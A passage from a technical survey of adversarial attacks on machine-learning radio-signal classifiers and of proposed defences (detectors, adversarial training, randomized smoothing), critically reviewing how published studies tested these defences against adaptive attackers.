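The rejection rules in the earlier sections are designed to catch unfamiliar signals, but an attacker can get past them by using gradients to alter a signal or by correcting for a transmitter's flaws. One defense is to add a detector that looks for signs of manipulation. Researchers have proposed many such detectors for images and a few for radio. The published detection rates are often high, but they depend heavily on how much the attacker in the test knew about the detector.

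### What a fair test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified. The attacker may use full knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. Any later change to the defence requires a new attack.

A tester with several attacks should score the system on each input against the attack that works best on that input. If one attack fools a system on half the signals and another fools it on the other half, the system is 50% accurate against each attack alone, but an opponent who can use both can fool it on every signal.

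Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of altered images against three kinds of attackers: white-box attackers, those who had to train a substitute model, and those who did not know about the detector. The white-box attacks got past all ten detectors. The table shows results for three of the detectors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the average distance between the original and altered images.

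| Detector | Attacks detected when the attacker ignores the detector | Success of the adaptive attack | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.05 |
| Extra "altered" class in the classifier | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the classifier | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The two detectors with nearly perfect results against an ignorant attacker forced an informed one to make changes only 10% to 13% larger.

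The adaptive attacks work by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the attacker minimises. For a detector that checks how close an input's features lie to those of training examples, much like the distance-based rejection rules for radio, Carlini and Wagner minimised:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\big(\ell(x')+\max(s(x')-m,\,0)\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered version of $x$, and $\ell$ falls as the classifier favours the attacker's target class more strongly. The score $s$ is higher for more suspicious inputs, $m$ is the median score of the training examples, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily evasion is weighted against keeping the change small. The last term is zero once the altered input is less suspicious than half of the training examples, so lowering its score further does not help the attack.

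The choice of loss can decide the result of a test. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the randomised copies with a combined loss, the detector still caught 60% of the attempts. They traced the failure to the detector's score, which depends on softmax probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ balanced the terms of the loss. They then averaged the ordinary attack loss over many fixed copies of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have seemed fairly good. This detector was still the best of the ten, since it forced changes about five times larger on colour photographs, but these larger changes were still invisible to people.

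#### When designers run the adaptive test themselves

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nonetheless got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). One of these defences, which resembles a recent radio detector, compares the network's raw scores with and without added noise. Its designers assumed that random noise disturbs the classification of an altered image more than that of an ordinary one, and they reported that the defence caught 71.4% of attacks.

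Standard attacks fail against this detector in two ways. Attacks that seek the smallest change leave the image near a class boundary, where noise easily flips the label. Attacks that maximize the loss make the network more confident than it ever is about ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its raw scores matched that image's, the same idea as the attack on OpenMax's class averages. Detection fell to 17%, and to 10% for a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the gradient over the random noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate. The detector's designers had also tried averaging over the noise, but they used the standard loss, and their attack rarely worked.

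The number of steps and restarts also matters. Another defence makes the network's output jump erratically when the input changes slightly. Its original evaluation used attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. According to Tramèr and colleagues, restarting from different random points can often cut accuracy by 10% or more. Their attack took 100 steps and estimated each step's direction from 20,000 random perturbations. It reduced accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version trained on attacked images.

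An adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence is probably too weak, as with the ROSS detector. An attack is also suspect if it sometimes fails with no limit on how much it can change the input, since an attacker who can replace the whole input should always succeed.

#### A fixed false-alarm rate

Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report, at minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. A detector can have high accuracy or AUROC and still have a poor detection rate at the threshold an operator would use. On a radio monitor, the detector's false alarms add to those of the rejection rule, so a rule with 5% false alarms and a detector with 1% can together reject up to 6% of known signals.

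*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the same series of broken defences and concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models.

### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

A detector only has to notice that an input has been altered, not classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is at most a factor of two in the size of the perturbation, if computing time is unlimited.

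Let $f$ be a classifier that may also reject, and let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs. Its robust risk is the share of inputs $x$, with correct label $y$, on which it can fail:

$$R_{\text{det}}^{\varepsilon}=\Pr\Big(f(x)\neq y\ \ \text{or}\ \ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\text{reject}\}\ \text{for some}\ \hat{x}\ \text{with}\ d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon\Big)$$

The system has to name the unaltered input correctly, which rules out a detector that rejects everything. It may either reject an altered input or name it correctly. From any such system, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier with no reject option, which handles an altered input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

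1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ names a class, output that class.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that $f$ does not reject, and output the class that $f$ gives to that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose that $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and that an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search always finds a point that $f$ accepts, because $x$ itself is such a point and is within reach. The point it finds lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where $f$ never gives a wrong class, so the output is correct. The new classifier therefore withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ on every input where $f$ withstands detection-evading changes of up to $\varepsilon$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number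 of errors can correct half as many.

A classifier built from a detector has to run a search that makes it far too slow to use. Tramèr argues that its existence is still surprising, because nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it compute for longer on each input. The evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robustness, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim of strong detection is therefore about as surprising as a claim of equally strong classification at half the distance.

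Tramèr applied this check to 14 published image detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was claimed to keep 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. The evaluation of another detector allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

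Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against any change of up to 4/255 per value, and a detector had 37% against any change of up to 8/255.

#### Using the result on radio signals

A radio attacker usually has a limit on perturbation power, which is proportional to the square of the distance between the original and perturbed signals. Half the distance is a quarter of the power, or 6 dB less. A detector that withstands perturbations up to a given distance implies a slow classifier that withstands them up to half that distance. If the detector withstands perturbations as strong as the noise, the classifier would therefore withstand perturbations 6 dB below the noise.

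Testing a detector of manipulated signals requires its false-alarm rate and detection rate at the same threshold. Tramèr bounds the robust risk by the sum of the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate. An AUROC value alone gives no useful bound.

The theorem covers only altered inputs from known classes. An unknown signal has no correct label, and a good system should reject it and everything near it. Tramèr's search would then find no accepted point and end in a guess, so strong rejection of disguised unknown signals does not imply a breakthrough in classification. The definition also counts every rejection of an altered known signal as a success, so a false novelty attack would never lower the score.

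### Neural rejection

Zhang and colleagues, whose rule for sizing perturbations came up earlier, describe their system as the first defence against adversarial examples for modulation classifiers. It reuses the convolutional network of O'Shea and his co-authors but replaces the final decision. A second classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), takes the features $h$ from the network's last layer and computes a score for each modulation:

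$$S_k(h)=\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}+b$$

The $h_i$ are the features of selected training signals, and $w_i$, $\gamma$ and $b$ are constants. Each class has its own weights $w_i$ and its own $b$. The system assigns the signal to the class with the highest score, or rejects it if that score is not above a threshold $\Theta$. The method relies on adversarial perturbations having larger effects deeper in the network. Zhang and colleagues compared the features of ordinary signals with those of attacked and merely noisy ones, and found that only the attack produced a large difference in the last layer.

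They also changed the network's training in two ways. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to about 0.91 and raises the other ten from 0 to about 0.01, which discourages extreme confidence. Random noise added to the training signals makes the network less sensitive to small changes. According to a linear estimate, the two changes together raised the smallest perturbation that changes the label from 0.00113 to 0.00167 per value, or by about 3.4 dB.

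The test meets several of the requirements for a fair test. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of the unaltered signals that the system classified correctly. The attacker knew the whole system, computed gradients through both the network and the SVM, and tried each modulation as a target. An attack succeeded only if the label was wrong and the top score was above $\Theta$. The table gives the share of attacked signals that each system rejected or classified correctly, at a nominal SNR of 10 dB. PNR is the perturbation-to-noise ratio, and an undefended network cannot reject signals.

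| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Neural rejection, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Neural rejection, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QAM64 | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| CPFSK | 65.7% | 97.8% | 1.6% | 34.5% |
| GFSK | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
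| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| AM-DSB | 61.0% | 85.9% | 21.0% | 61.3% |

The average over these nine modulations rises from 43% to 74% at −10 dB and from 7% to 32% at 0 dB. Zhang and colleagues left out QAM16 and wideband FM because the system already did badly on them without an attack. At 0 dB the defence hardly helps with QPSK, and about 98% of attacked QPSK signals are accepted with the wrong label.

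These figures probably still overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker took a single gradient step at full strength. If a step moves the features far from all the $h_i$, every exponential in the SVM formula shrinks towards zero and each score approaches its constant $b$, which would normally mean rejection. An iterated attack could change direction before that happened. The attacker also minimised $S_y-S_t$, for true class $y$ and target $t$, which uses part of the perturbation to lower $S_y$ even when $S_t$ is already the largest score and only needs to rise above $\Theta$.

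The scoring also favours the defence. Zhang and colleagues count a rejection as an error when there is no attack and as a success when there is one. A signal that the system would have rejected anyway therefore counts as a success once an attacker alters it. In their conclusion, they state that they used real radio signals, but they ran the experiments on the simulated RadioML data.

An unknown sender's task differs slightly from the one in this test, because the sender has no true-class score to lower and only has to raise one score above $\Theta$. The study did not hold out any modulations as unknown.

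### Statistical checks on peaks and confidence

*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposes two tests for unusual statistics. In its scenario, a jammer listens for BPSK, which many systems use for the opening of a packet. A transmitter disguises its BPSK as another modulation to avoid being jammed, and the jammer tries to detect the manipulation.

The first test uses the peak-to-average power ratio, which differs between modulations:

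$$\mathrm{PAPR}=\frac{\max_n\,(I_n^2+Q_n^2)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (I_n^2+Q_n^2)}$$

A small perturbation barely changes the plotted $I$ and $Q$ values but affects the signal's amplitude more visibly. The second test uses the entropy of the softmax output, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is low when the classifier is confident and high when it spreads its probability over several classes. In both cases, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the values from a set of suspect signals with those from a set of ordinary ones. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same source.

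The experiment used four simulated modulations in windows of 1,024 samples and a one-step attack that changed each value by at most 0.1. The table gives the p-values for sets of 50 signals. In the "ordinary" columns, neither set contained altered signals, so a small p-value there is a false alarm.

| Modulation | Peaks, altered | Peaks, ordinary | Entropy, altered | Entropy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
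| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.004 | below $10^{-21}$ | 0.67 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | below $10^{-21}$ | 0.36 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | below $10^{-14}$ | 0.16 |
| QAM16 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |

Entropy clearly separated altered signals from ordinary ones for all four modulations. The peaks test missed the attack on QAM16, although the p-value fell to 0.014 with sets of 200 signals. Two of the eight comparisons between ordinary sets gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, which would have been false alarms. Apparently, either sets of 50 are too small for a reliable threshold or ordinary signals vary more than the test assumes.

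These results are for groups of signals and don't give a detection rate for a single signal. A monitor that follows one sender for a while could collect 50 windows, but a sender who alters only a few of them would be harder to notice.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller did not test an attacker who knew about either check. The entropy test probably works so well because a single small step often leaves the classifier undecided between classes. Iterated attacks such as OSAttack keep raising the probability of one class, so an attacker could stop when the entropy reached a typical value. The peak-to-average ratio has a usable gradient, so an attacker could add it to the loss.

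Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect the peaks test to work over the air, because a radio path that weakens a signal reduces its peaks and its average in the same proportion. This holds for a single path, but delayed echoes overlap with later symbols and can change the peaks, and a transmitter's amplifier may flatten them. The data were simulated, and Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller leave open whether the entropy test would work over the air.

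### A detector tested on generated impostors

Dhakal, Shekhar and Niure Kandel (2025) combine real rogue radios with artificial ones in *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*. They recorded ten software radios of the same model, all stationary in one laboratory. They treated seven as genuine and two as rogue, and used the tenth to help set the rejection threshold. A convolutional network learned to identify the seven genuine radios. The system divides the network's raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even, and rejects a signal when the highest probability is below 0.1987.

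A generative adversarial network trained on recordings of the genuine devices produced 1,000 fake signals, which were used only to test the detector. The system accepted 97.6% of genuine signals, a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and rejected 96.7% of the rogue ones.

The detection rate for rogue signals combines 3,984 signals from the two real rogue radios with the 1,000 generated ones, and Dhakal and colleagues do not give separate rates. The system missed about 164 signals, so it caught between 84% and 100% of the generated ones, depending on how many of the misses were generated. The result for the real rogue radios is more informative, because the system caught at least 95.9% of their signals even if they account for every miss. Radios of the same model are a hard case for fingerprinting, but the test included only two rogue devices.

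The detector was also hard to fool because the generator trained against its own discriminator and got no feedback from the detector. The attacker in Karunaratne and colleagues' study did get feedback, in the form of accept and reject decisions. To show that the fakes were realistic, Dhakal and colleagues compared the means and covariances of the real and generated samples and found them close. These statistics describe a signal's overall spread and can miss device fingerprints, which are much finer. The fakes went straight into the classifier, so no transmitter added its own flaws to them.

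The threshold itself is low. With seven classes, the top probability can never fall below 1/7, or 0.143. If the other six raw scores are equal, the top one needs to exceed them by only about 1 point to reach 0.1987 at this temperature:

$$\frac{e^{d/2.5}}{e^{d/2.5}+6}=0.1987\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\approx0.99$$

Ordinary rogue signals seldom produced even that much preference for one device. An attacker with access to the network's gradients would need to create only a slight preference, a kind of change that the attacks in the earlier sections achieve easily. Nobody has reported testing this system against such an attack.

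### NoiFi

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues presented the NoiFi detector in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* at a conference in June 2026. It protects WiFi sensing, in which a network recognises a person's gestures or activities from how their body disturbs WiFi signals. The network's input is a table of channel state information, which an attacker alters so that, for example, a harmless gesture looks like a command to unlock a door.

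NoiFi relies on the idea that an adversarial perturbation works only because of its exact arrangement, while ordinary noise has no arrangement to lose. It checks an input $x$ in four steps:

1. An autoencoder trained to remove noise produces a cleaned version $A(x)$. The difference, $\eta=x-A(x)$, is an estimate of the noise.
2. NoiFi shuffles the values of $\eta$ at random to make five scrambled copies $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_5$.
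3. The classifier's own feature layers $F$ process $\eta$ and the copies.
4. The score is the average distance between the features of $\eta$ and those of the copies, and a high score means an attack:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lVert F(\eta)-F(\eta_j)\rVert$$

#### Results against standard attacks

The experiments covered two datasets, UT-HAR (seven human activities) and RoboFiSense (eight movements of a robot arm). AUROC ranged from 0.936 to 1.000 over four kinds of attack, including attacks made on a substitute classifier. The detection rate at about 1% false alarms varied much more. On UT-HAR, when the attacker used the real classifier, NoiFi detected 99% to 100% of the signals from two iterated attacks and a universal perturbation. It detected only 45% of the signals from the one-step attack, despite an AUROC of 0.960, while MagNet, an older detector, detected 98% of them.

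The one-step attack fooled the classifier 72% of the time, and NoiFi missed 55% of its signals. If both figures describe the same 100 signals, at least 27% of them fooled the classifier and went undetected, even though this is the simplest gradient attack and requires no knowledge of NoiFi. Scoring each input by its most successful attack would have shown this, but reporting each attack in a separate row makes the weak one-step attack look like an exception.

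The comparison signals also favour the detector. Shahriar and colleagues made a "benign" example from each of the 100 perturbations by shuffling it, the same operation NoiFi uses. Their F1 scores imply one false alarm among the 100 benign examples, so the true false-alarm rate could be several percent. They tried other kinds of noise too, and the AUROC for separating an iterated attack from random spikes and bursts stayed at 0.979 or higher. They did not test a new room or new furniture. Either would cause structured changes absent from the autoencoder's training data, and NoiFi might flag these as attacks.

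For UT-HAR, the reported perturbation norms are 127 to 136 over a table of 45,000 values, or about 0.6 per value. The adaptive test assumes inputs between 0 and 1 and allows changes of 0.05 to 0.15. Unless the two experiments scaled the inputs differently, the standard attacks were several times larger than the adaptive ones and were hardly subtle.

#### How Shahriar and colleagues built the adaptive attack

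The adaptive attacker tries to raise the classifier's loss $J$ and lower NoiFi's score at the same time:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-w\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert F(\delta)-F(\delta_j)\rVert\right],\qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The $\delta_j$ are $n$ shuffled copies of the perturbation $\delta$, and $w$ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The attack took 100 steps and averaged each gradient over ten random draws. It generated ten candidates for each input and, of those that fooled the classifier, kept one with the lowest score. Shahriar and colleagues ran it on UT-HAR with nine values of $w$ from 0 to 100. As $w$ rose, the attack fooled the classifier less often, and the AUROC stayed close to 1.

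This is the most careful adaptive test among the radio defences here, with enough steps, several candidates and proper treatment of the randomness. Its main weakness is that it leaves out the first stage of the defence, because its formula uses the perturbation $\delta$ where NoiFi uses the autoencoder's estimate $\eta$. An attacker who included that stage could look for a perturbation that the autoencoder mistakes for part of the clean signal. Little of the perturbation would then reach $\eta$, so NoiFi would have little to shuffle. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence for this reason.

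The attack also uses the standard classification term, which tends to produce unusually confident errors. The noise-based image detector fell to 0% only after the attackers replaced that term with one that imitates an ordinary input. A natural next attack on NoiFi would match the features of an ordinary example from another class.

Shahriar and colleagues left out gradient-free attacks as too slow for a live system. They measured 4.4 milliseconds for the one-step attack, 242 milliseconds for a gradient-free attack called Square, and 37 seconds for one that uses only the predicted label. But an attacker does not always have to work live, and the paper's main experiment uses a universal perturbation that the attacker computes in advance. Gradient-free attacks also help test whether a defence is robust or merely has gradients that are hard to follow.

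The results against adaptive attacks are given as AUROC, apparently for the attacks that still fooled the classifier. An operator would need to know the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and pass NoiFi at a fixed false-alarm rate. All the perturbations were applied directly to the channel data, although the attackers Shahriar and colleagues describe would have to alter the radio signal itself. NoiFi has no unknown classes to reject, so using it in an open-set recogniser would require a separate test with disguised unknown signals.

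### How the tests compare

The table sets out the radio tests in this section. None of them transmitted a manipulated signal by radio.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Adaptive? | Over the air? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection (Zhang and colleagues) | One gradient step towards each class, through the whole system | Partly: knew the threshold, but took a single step | No | Rejected or correctly named 2% (QPSK) to 61% (AM-DSB) of attacked signals at a PNR of 0 dB, with 10% false alarms |
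| Peak-to-average power test (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller) | One gradient step on the classifier | No | No | Noticed the attack in sets of 50 signals for three of four modulations; no detection rate |
| Softmax entropy test (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller) | One gradient step on the classifier | No | No | Noticed the attack in sets of 50 signals for all four modulations; no detection rate |
| Softmax threshold (Dhakal and colleagues) | Two rogue radios and 1,000 generated signals | No | Rogue radios only | Rejected 96.7% of both kinds together, with 2.4% false alarms |
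| NoiFi, standard attacks (Shahriar and colleagues) | One-step, iterated and universal perturbations | No | No | AUROC 0.936 to 1.000; detection as low as 45% at about 1% false alarms |
| NoiFi, adaptive attack (Shahriar and colleagues) | 100 steps against the classifier and NoiFi's score | Partly: left out the autoencoder | No | AUROC close to 1 on one dataset; no detection rate |

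## Making the classifier and its input harder to fool

The detectors in the previous section leave the vulnerable classifier unchanged and add a check that an opponent may also be able to fool. Engineers can instead change the classifier, the signal it receives or the system around it. Most published tests of these defences use only known modulations. They measure whether the system still classifies an altered QPSK signal as QPSK, but give little evidence of whether it rejects a disguised unknown signal.

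### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on the $N$ training signals. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done its worst to every signal within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

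Here $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any value in the window. For each batch of signals, training runs an attack such as PGD on the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered signals. Training is slow because the weights change after each batch, so the attack has to be run again for the next one.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, began by measuring how vulnerable undefended classifiers are. White noise needed about 28 dB more power than a one-step attack to do the same damage to a neural network. Classifiers built on hand-designed statistics were no safer. An attack 20 dB weaker than the signal reduced the accuracy of one four-modulation classifier from 97.7% to 25%, the same as random guessing.

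The same three researchers then tried adversarial training in *SafeAMC* (2021). The table shows their larger network's accuracy on 24 simulated modulations, averaged over signals from −20 to 30 dB. The columns give attack strength relative to the signal.

| Training | No attack | 25 dB below | 20 dB below | 15 dB below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signals | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks 20 dB below the signal | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
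| Attacks 15 dB below the signal | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

The test was fair to the attacker, who had access to the hardened network and took 20 gradient steps. Accuracy under attack nearly doubled at 20 dB, but accuracy on ordinary signals fell by 25 points. The hardened network therefore has higher overall accuracy only when more than about 63% of all signals are under attack. Training on stronger attacks made this network worse in every reported test, although it made a smaller network more resistant to attacks.

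Part of the loss comes from modulations that are close together. In a separate test on RadioML 2016.10A, the hardened network could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbation was strong enough to turn one into the other, and the spacing of the signal levels supports this. With both modulations scaled to an average power of 1, each QAM16 level is 0.13 to 0.15 from the nearest QAM64 level. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal, spread evenly over all values, moves each value by 0.07, about half that distance.

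Adversarial training is a problem for open-set recognition. If QAM64 is known and QAM16 is unknown, a network trained to ignore changes as large as the attacker's also ignores much of what distinguishes the two. Maroto and colleagues did not measure this effect because they trained and tested on the same modulations. Training on altered known signals also may not protect against altered unknown ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues had to train their image method on both.

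Maroto and colleagues altered a QPSK signal to try to make networks classify it as BPSK. The ordinary network was fooled although the constellation points had barely moved towards BPSK's. Against an adversarially trained network, the same perturbation power moved the points visibly towards BPSK's, but the network still wasn't fooled. These are single examples, but they suggest that an attacker has to really change the modulation to fool an adversarially trained network. An intruder who needs a receiver to read the signal would then damage their own message.

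### Attacks that differ from the training attacks

A network hardened against one attack may remain weak against others. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) retrained the network from O'Shea and co-authors on one-step attacks with a budget of 0.005. The retrained network did worse than the original when the attacker used a much smaller budget.

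Their solution uses a first network to estimate the attacker's budget from four options (0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005), then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that budget. At high SNR, accuracy under a one-step attack of 0.005 rose from about 10% to about 60%, compared with about 76% without an attack. The attack was strong because the values in their copy of RadioML 2016.10A are about 0.01 or less, far smaller than scaling each window to unit energy would give. At that scale, a change of 0.002 is only 10 dB below the signal, and a change of 0.005 is about 2 dB below it.

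The defence depended on training with the type of attack the adversary would use. Against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, classifiers trained on one-step attacks gained only about 8% in accuracy, while those trained on DeepFool reached 57% accuracy.

Zhang and his co-authors say the defence works against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defender, but their attacker steals the original network's weights before the defender retrains. The defender also trains the new classifiers on perturbations computed from that original network, so they have already been trained on the attacker's patterns. An attacker who knew about the two steps could target the budget estimator, making a heavily altered signal look unaltered so that it goes to the classifier with no hardening. The estimator already mistakes 24% of signals altered by 0.001 for unaltered ones.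 They did not test this attack or include unknown modulations.

#### Removing harmful samples

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, use Shapley values, which measure how much each part of an input adds to or takes away from the network's output for the correct class. Their method has three stages:

1. A detector decides whether a signal has been altered. It recognises about 97% of unaltered signals and sends them to the original classifier, so ordinary accuracy hardly suffers.
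2. For altered signals, the system computes Shapley values on 330 labelled signals under the same attack. It finds the positions in the window that do the most harm on average and deletes them from every signal.
3. Engineers fine-tune the classifier on 2,000 altered signals with those positions removed.

On RadioML 2016.10A signals above 7 dB, with a nominal budget of 0.1 per value, the defence raised accuracy over the undefended network by about 25 points against the one-step attack, 51 against one iterated attack and 34 against PGD. The iterated attacks were weaker than the budget implies. The first iterated attack took ten steps of 0.004, so it could change a value by at most 0.04. PGD started from a random change of up to 0.03 and took ten steps of 0.001 at every budget. Raising its budget from 0.025 to 0.1 therefore added only random noise, while the gradient steps could still change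 a value by at most 0.01. This may explain why the defence looked stable as the budget grew.

The method also needs labelled signals altered by the same attack as the unlabelled ones. Dong and colleagues assume that a cooperative transmitter sends these signals and that the attacker alters them too. But an attacker could leave the labelled signals unaltered, and a hostile sender of an unknown modulation would never supply them. The experiments used only known modulations, and the attacks targeted the classifier's loss without trying to evade the detector.

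#### Learning to adapt

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, combine attacks with ordinary shift. They use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly instead of training it for a single task. Each task $i$ is a pair of an attack method and a substitute network on which to compute the attack. Training alternates between two updates:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

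The first update adapts the weights to task $i$ using some of its signals (the support set). The second changes the starting weights $\theta$ so that the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ do well on the rest (the query set). The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes.

The network trains on RadioML 2016.10A and then adapts to the 2018 dataset, using the seven modulations found in both. For this it uses a few labelled signals and many unlabelled ones, and learns features that do not indicate which dataset a signal came from. The table gives the share of attacked signals that the network misclassifies. Random guessing among the seven classes would misclassify 85.7%.

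| Training on the first dataset | No adaptation | 5 labelled signals per class | 10 labelled signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signals | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

Meta-learning helps at every stage, but the best system still gets nearly four signals in ten wrong. Owfi and colleagues don't report the attack budget. They also don't report error rates without an attack, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost on unattacked signals.

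The test attacks, which they describe as unseen, were new only in their dataset and in their pairing of substitute network and attack method. They held out 5 of the 55 pairs formed from 11 networks and 5 methods. Each method occurs in 11 pairs, so the training must have included every method in at least six. The attacker worked on substitute networks and did not know about the defence. No modulation was unknown, and aligning the two datasets could pull unknown signals towards known classes, as Yao and colleagues warned for fingerprinting.

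### Adding noise and voting

Adversarial training gives no assurance about untried attacks, but randomised smoothing covers any attack below a certain size. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the signal, classifies each copy and outputs the class with the most votes.

Suppose the winning class would get a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the signal moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most copies land where they could have landed before and get the same label. In the worst case, a flat boundary between classes lies at right angles to $\delta$, and the winning class keeps a share of:

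$$p(\delta)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share stays above one half, and the label cannot change, as long as:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The radius $R$ holds for any network and any attack, even one by an opponent who knows the whole system. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

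The radius is small compared with the added noise. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, $R$ is about $2.33\sigma$. A window of 128 I/Q samples has 256 values, so the noise has an energy of about $256\sigma^2$, while the largest perturbation covered by the guarantee has an energy of only $5.4\sigma^2$, about 17 dB lower. Covering an attack 20 dB below the signal, like the one Maroto and colleagues used, would therefore require noise only 3 dB below the signal, and the classifier would still have to get 99% of the noisy copies right. For a window of 1,024 samples, the gap between the noise and the largest covered perturbation widens to about 26 dB, though a longer window also gives the classifier more information.

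*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* applied randomized smoothing to a modulation classifier in 2020 by adding Gaussian noise to the training signals, because a receiver seldom knows which attack to train against. The added noise lowers accuracy, and received signals are already noisy. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises plain smoothing as too generic for modulation signals and adds filtering to it. Dong and colleagues found that training with noise beat adversarial training against an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, although their own method beat both. Their result is an accuracy under one attack, which is much weaker evidence than a guaranteed radius.

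The Arizona study raises a more basic objection, that nobody can set a meaningful bound on a radio attacker's perturbation. The objection is strongest for an intruder who controls the entire signal and can change it as much as the message it carries allows.

Smoothing could also be applied to the rejection of unknown signals. A system could run any rejection rule on the noisy copies and take the majority decision. If the rule rejected 99% of the copies, no perturbation smaller than $2.33\sigma$ could get the signal accepted. Smoothing would not help with unknown signals that the rule already accepts, which were the majority in several of the modulation experiments. The radio studies of smoothing described here tested it only on classifying known modulations.

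### Cleaning the signal first

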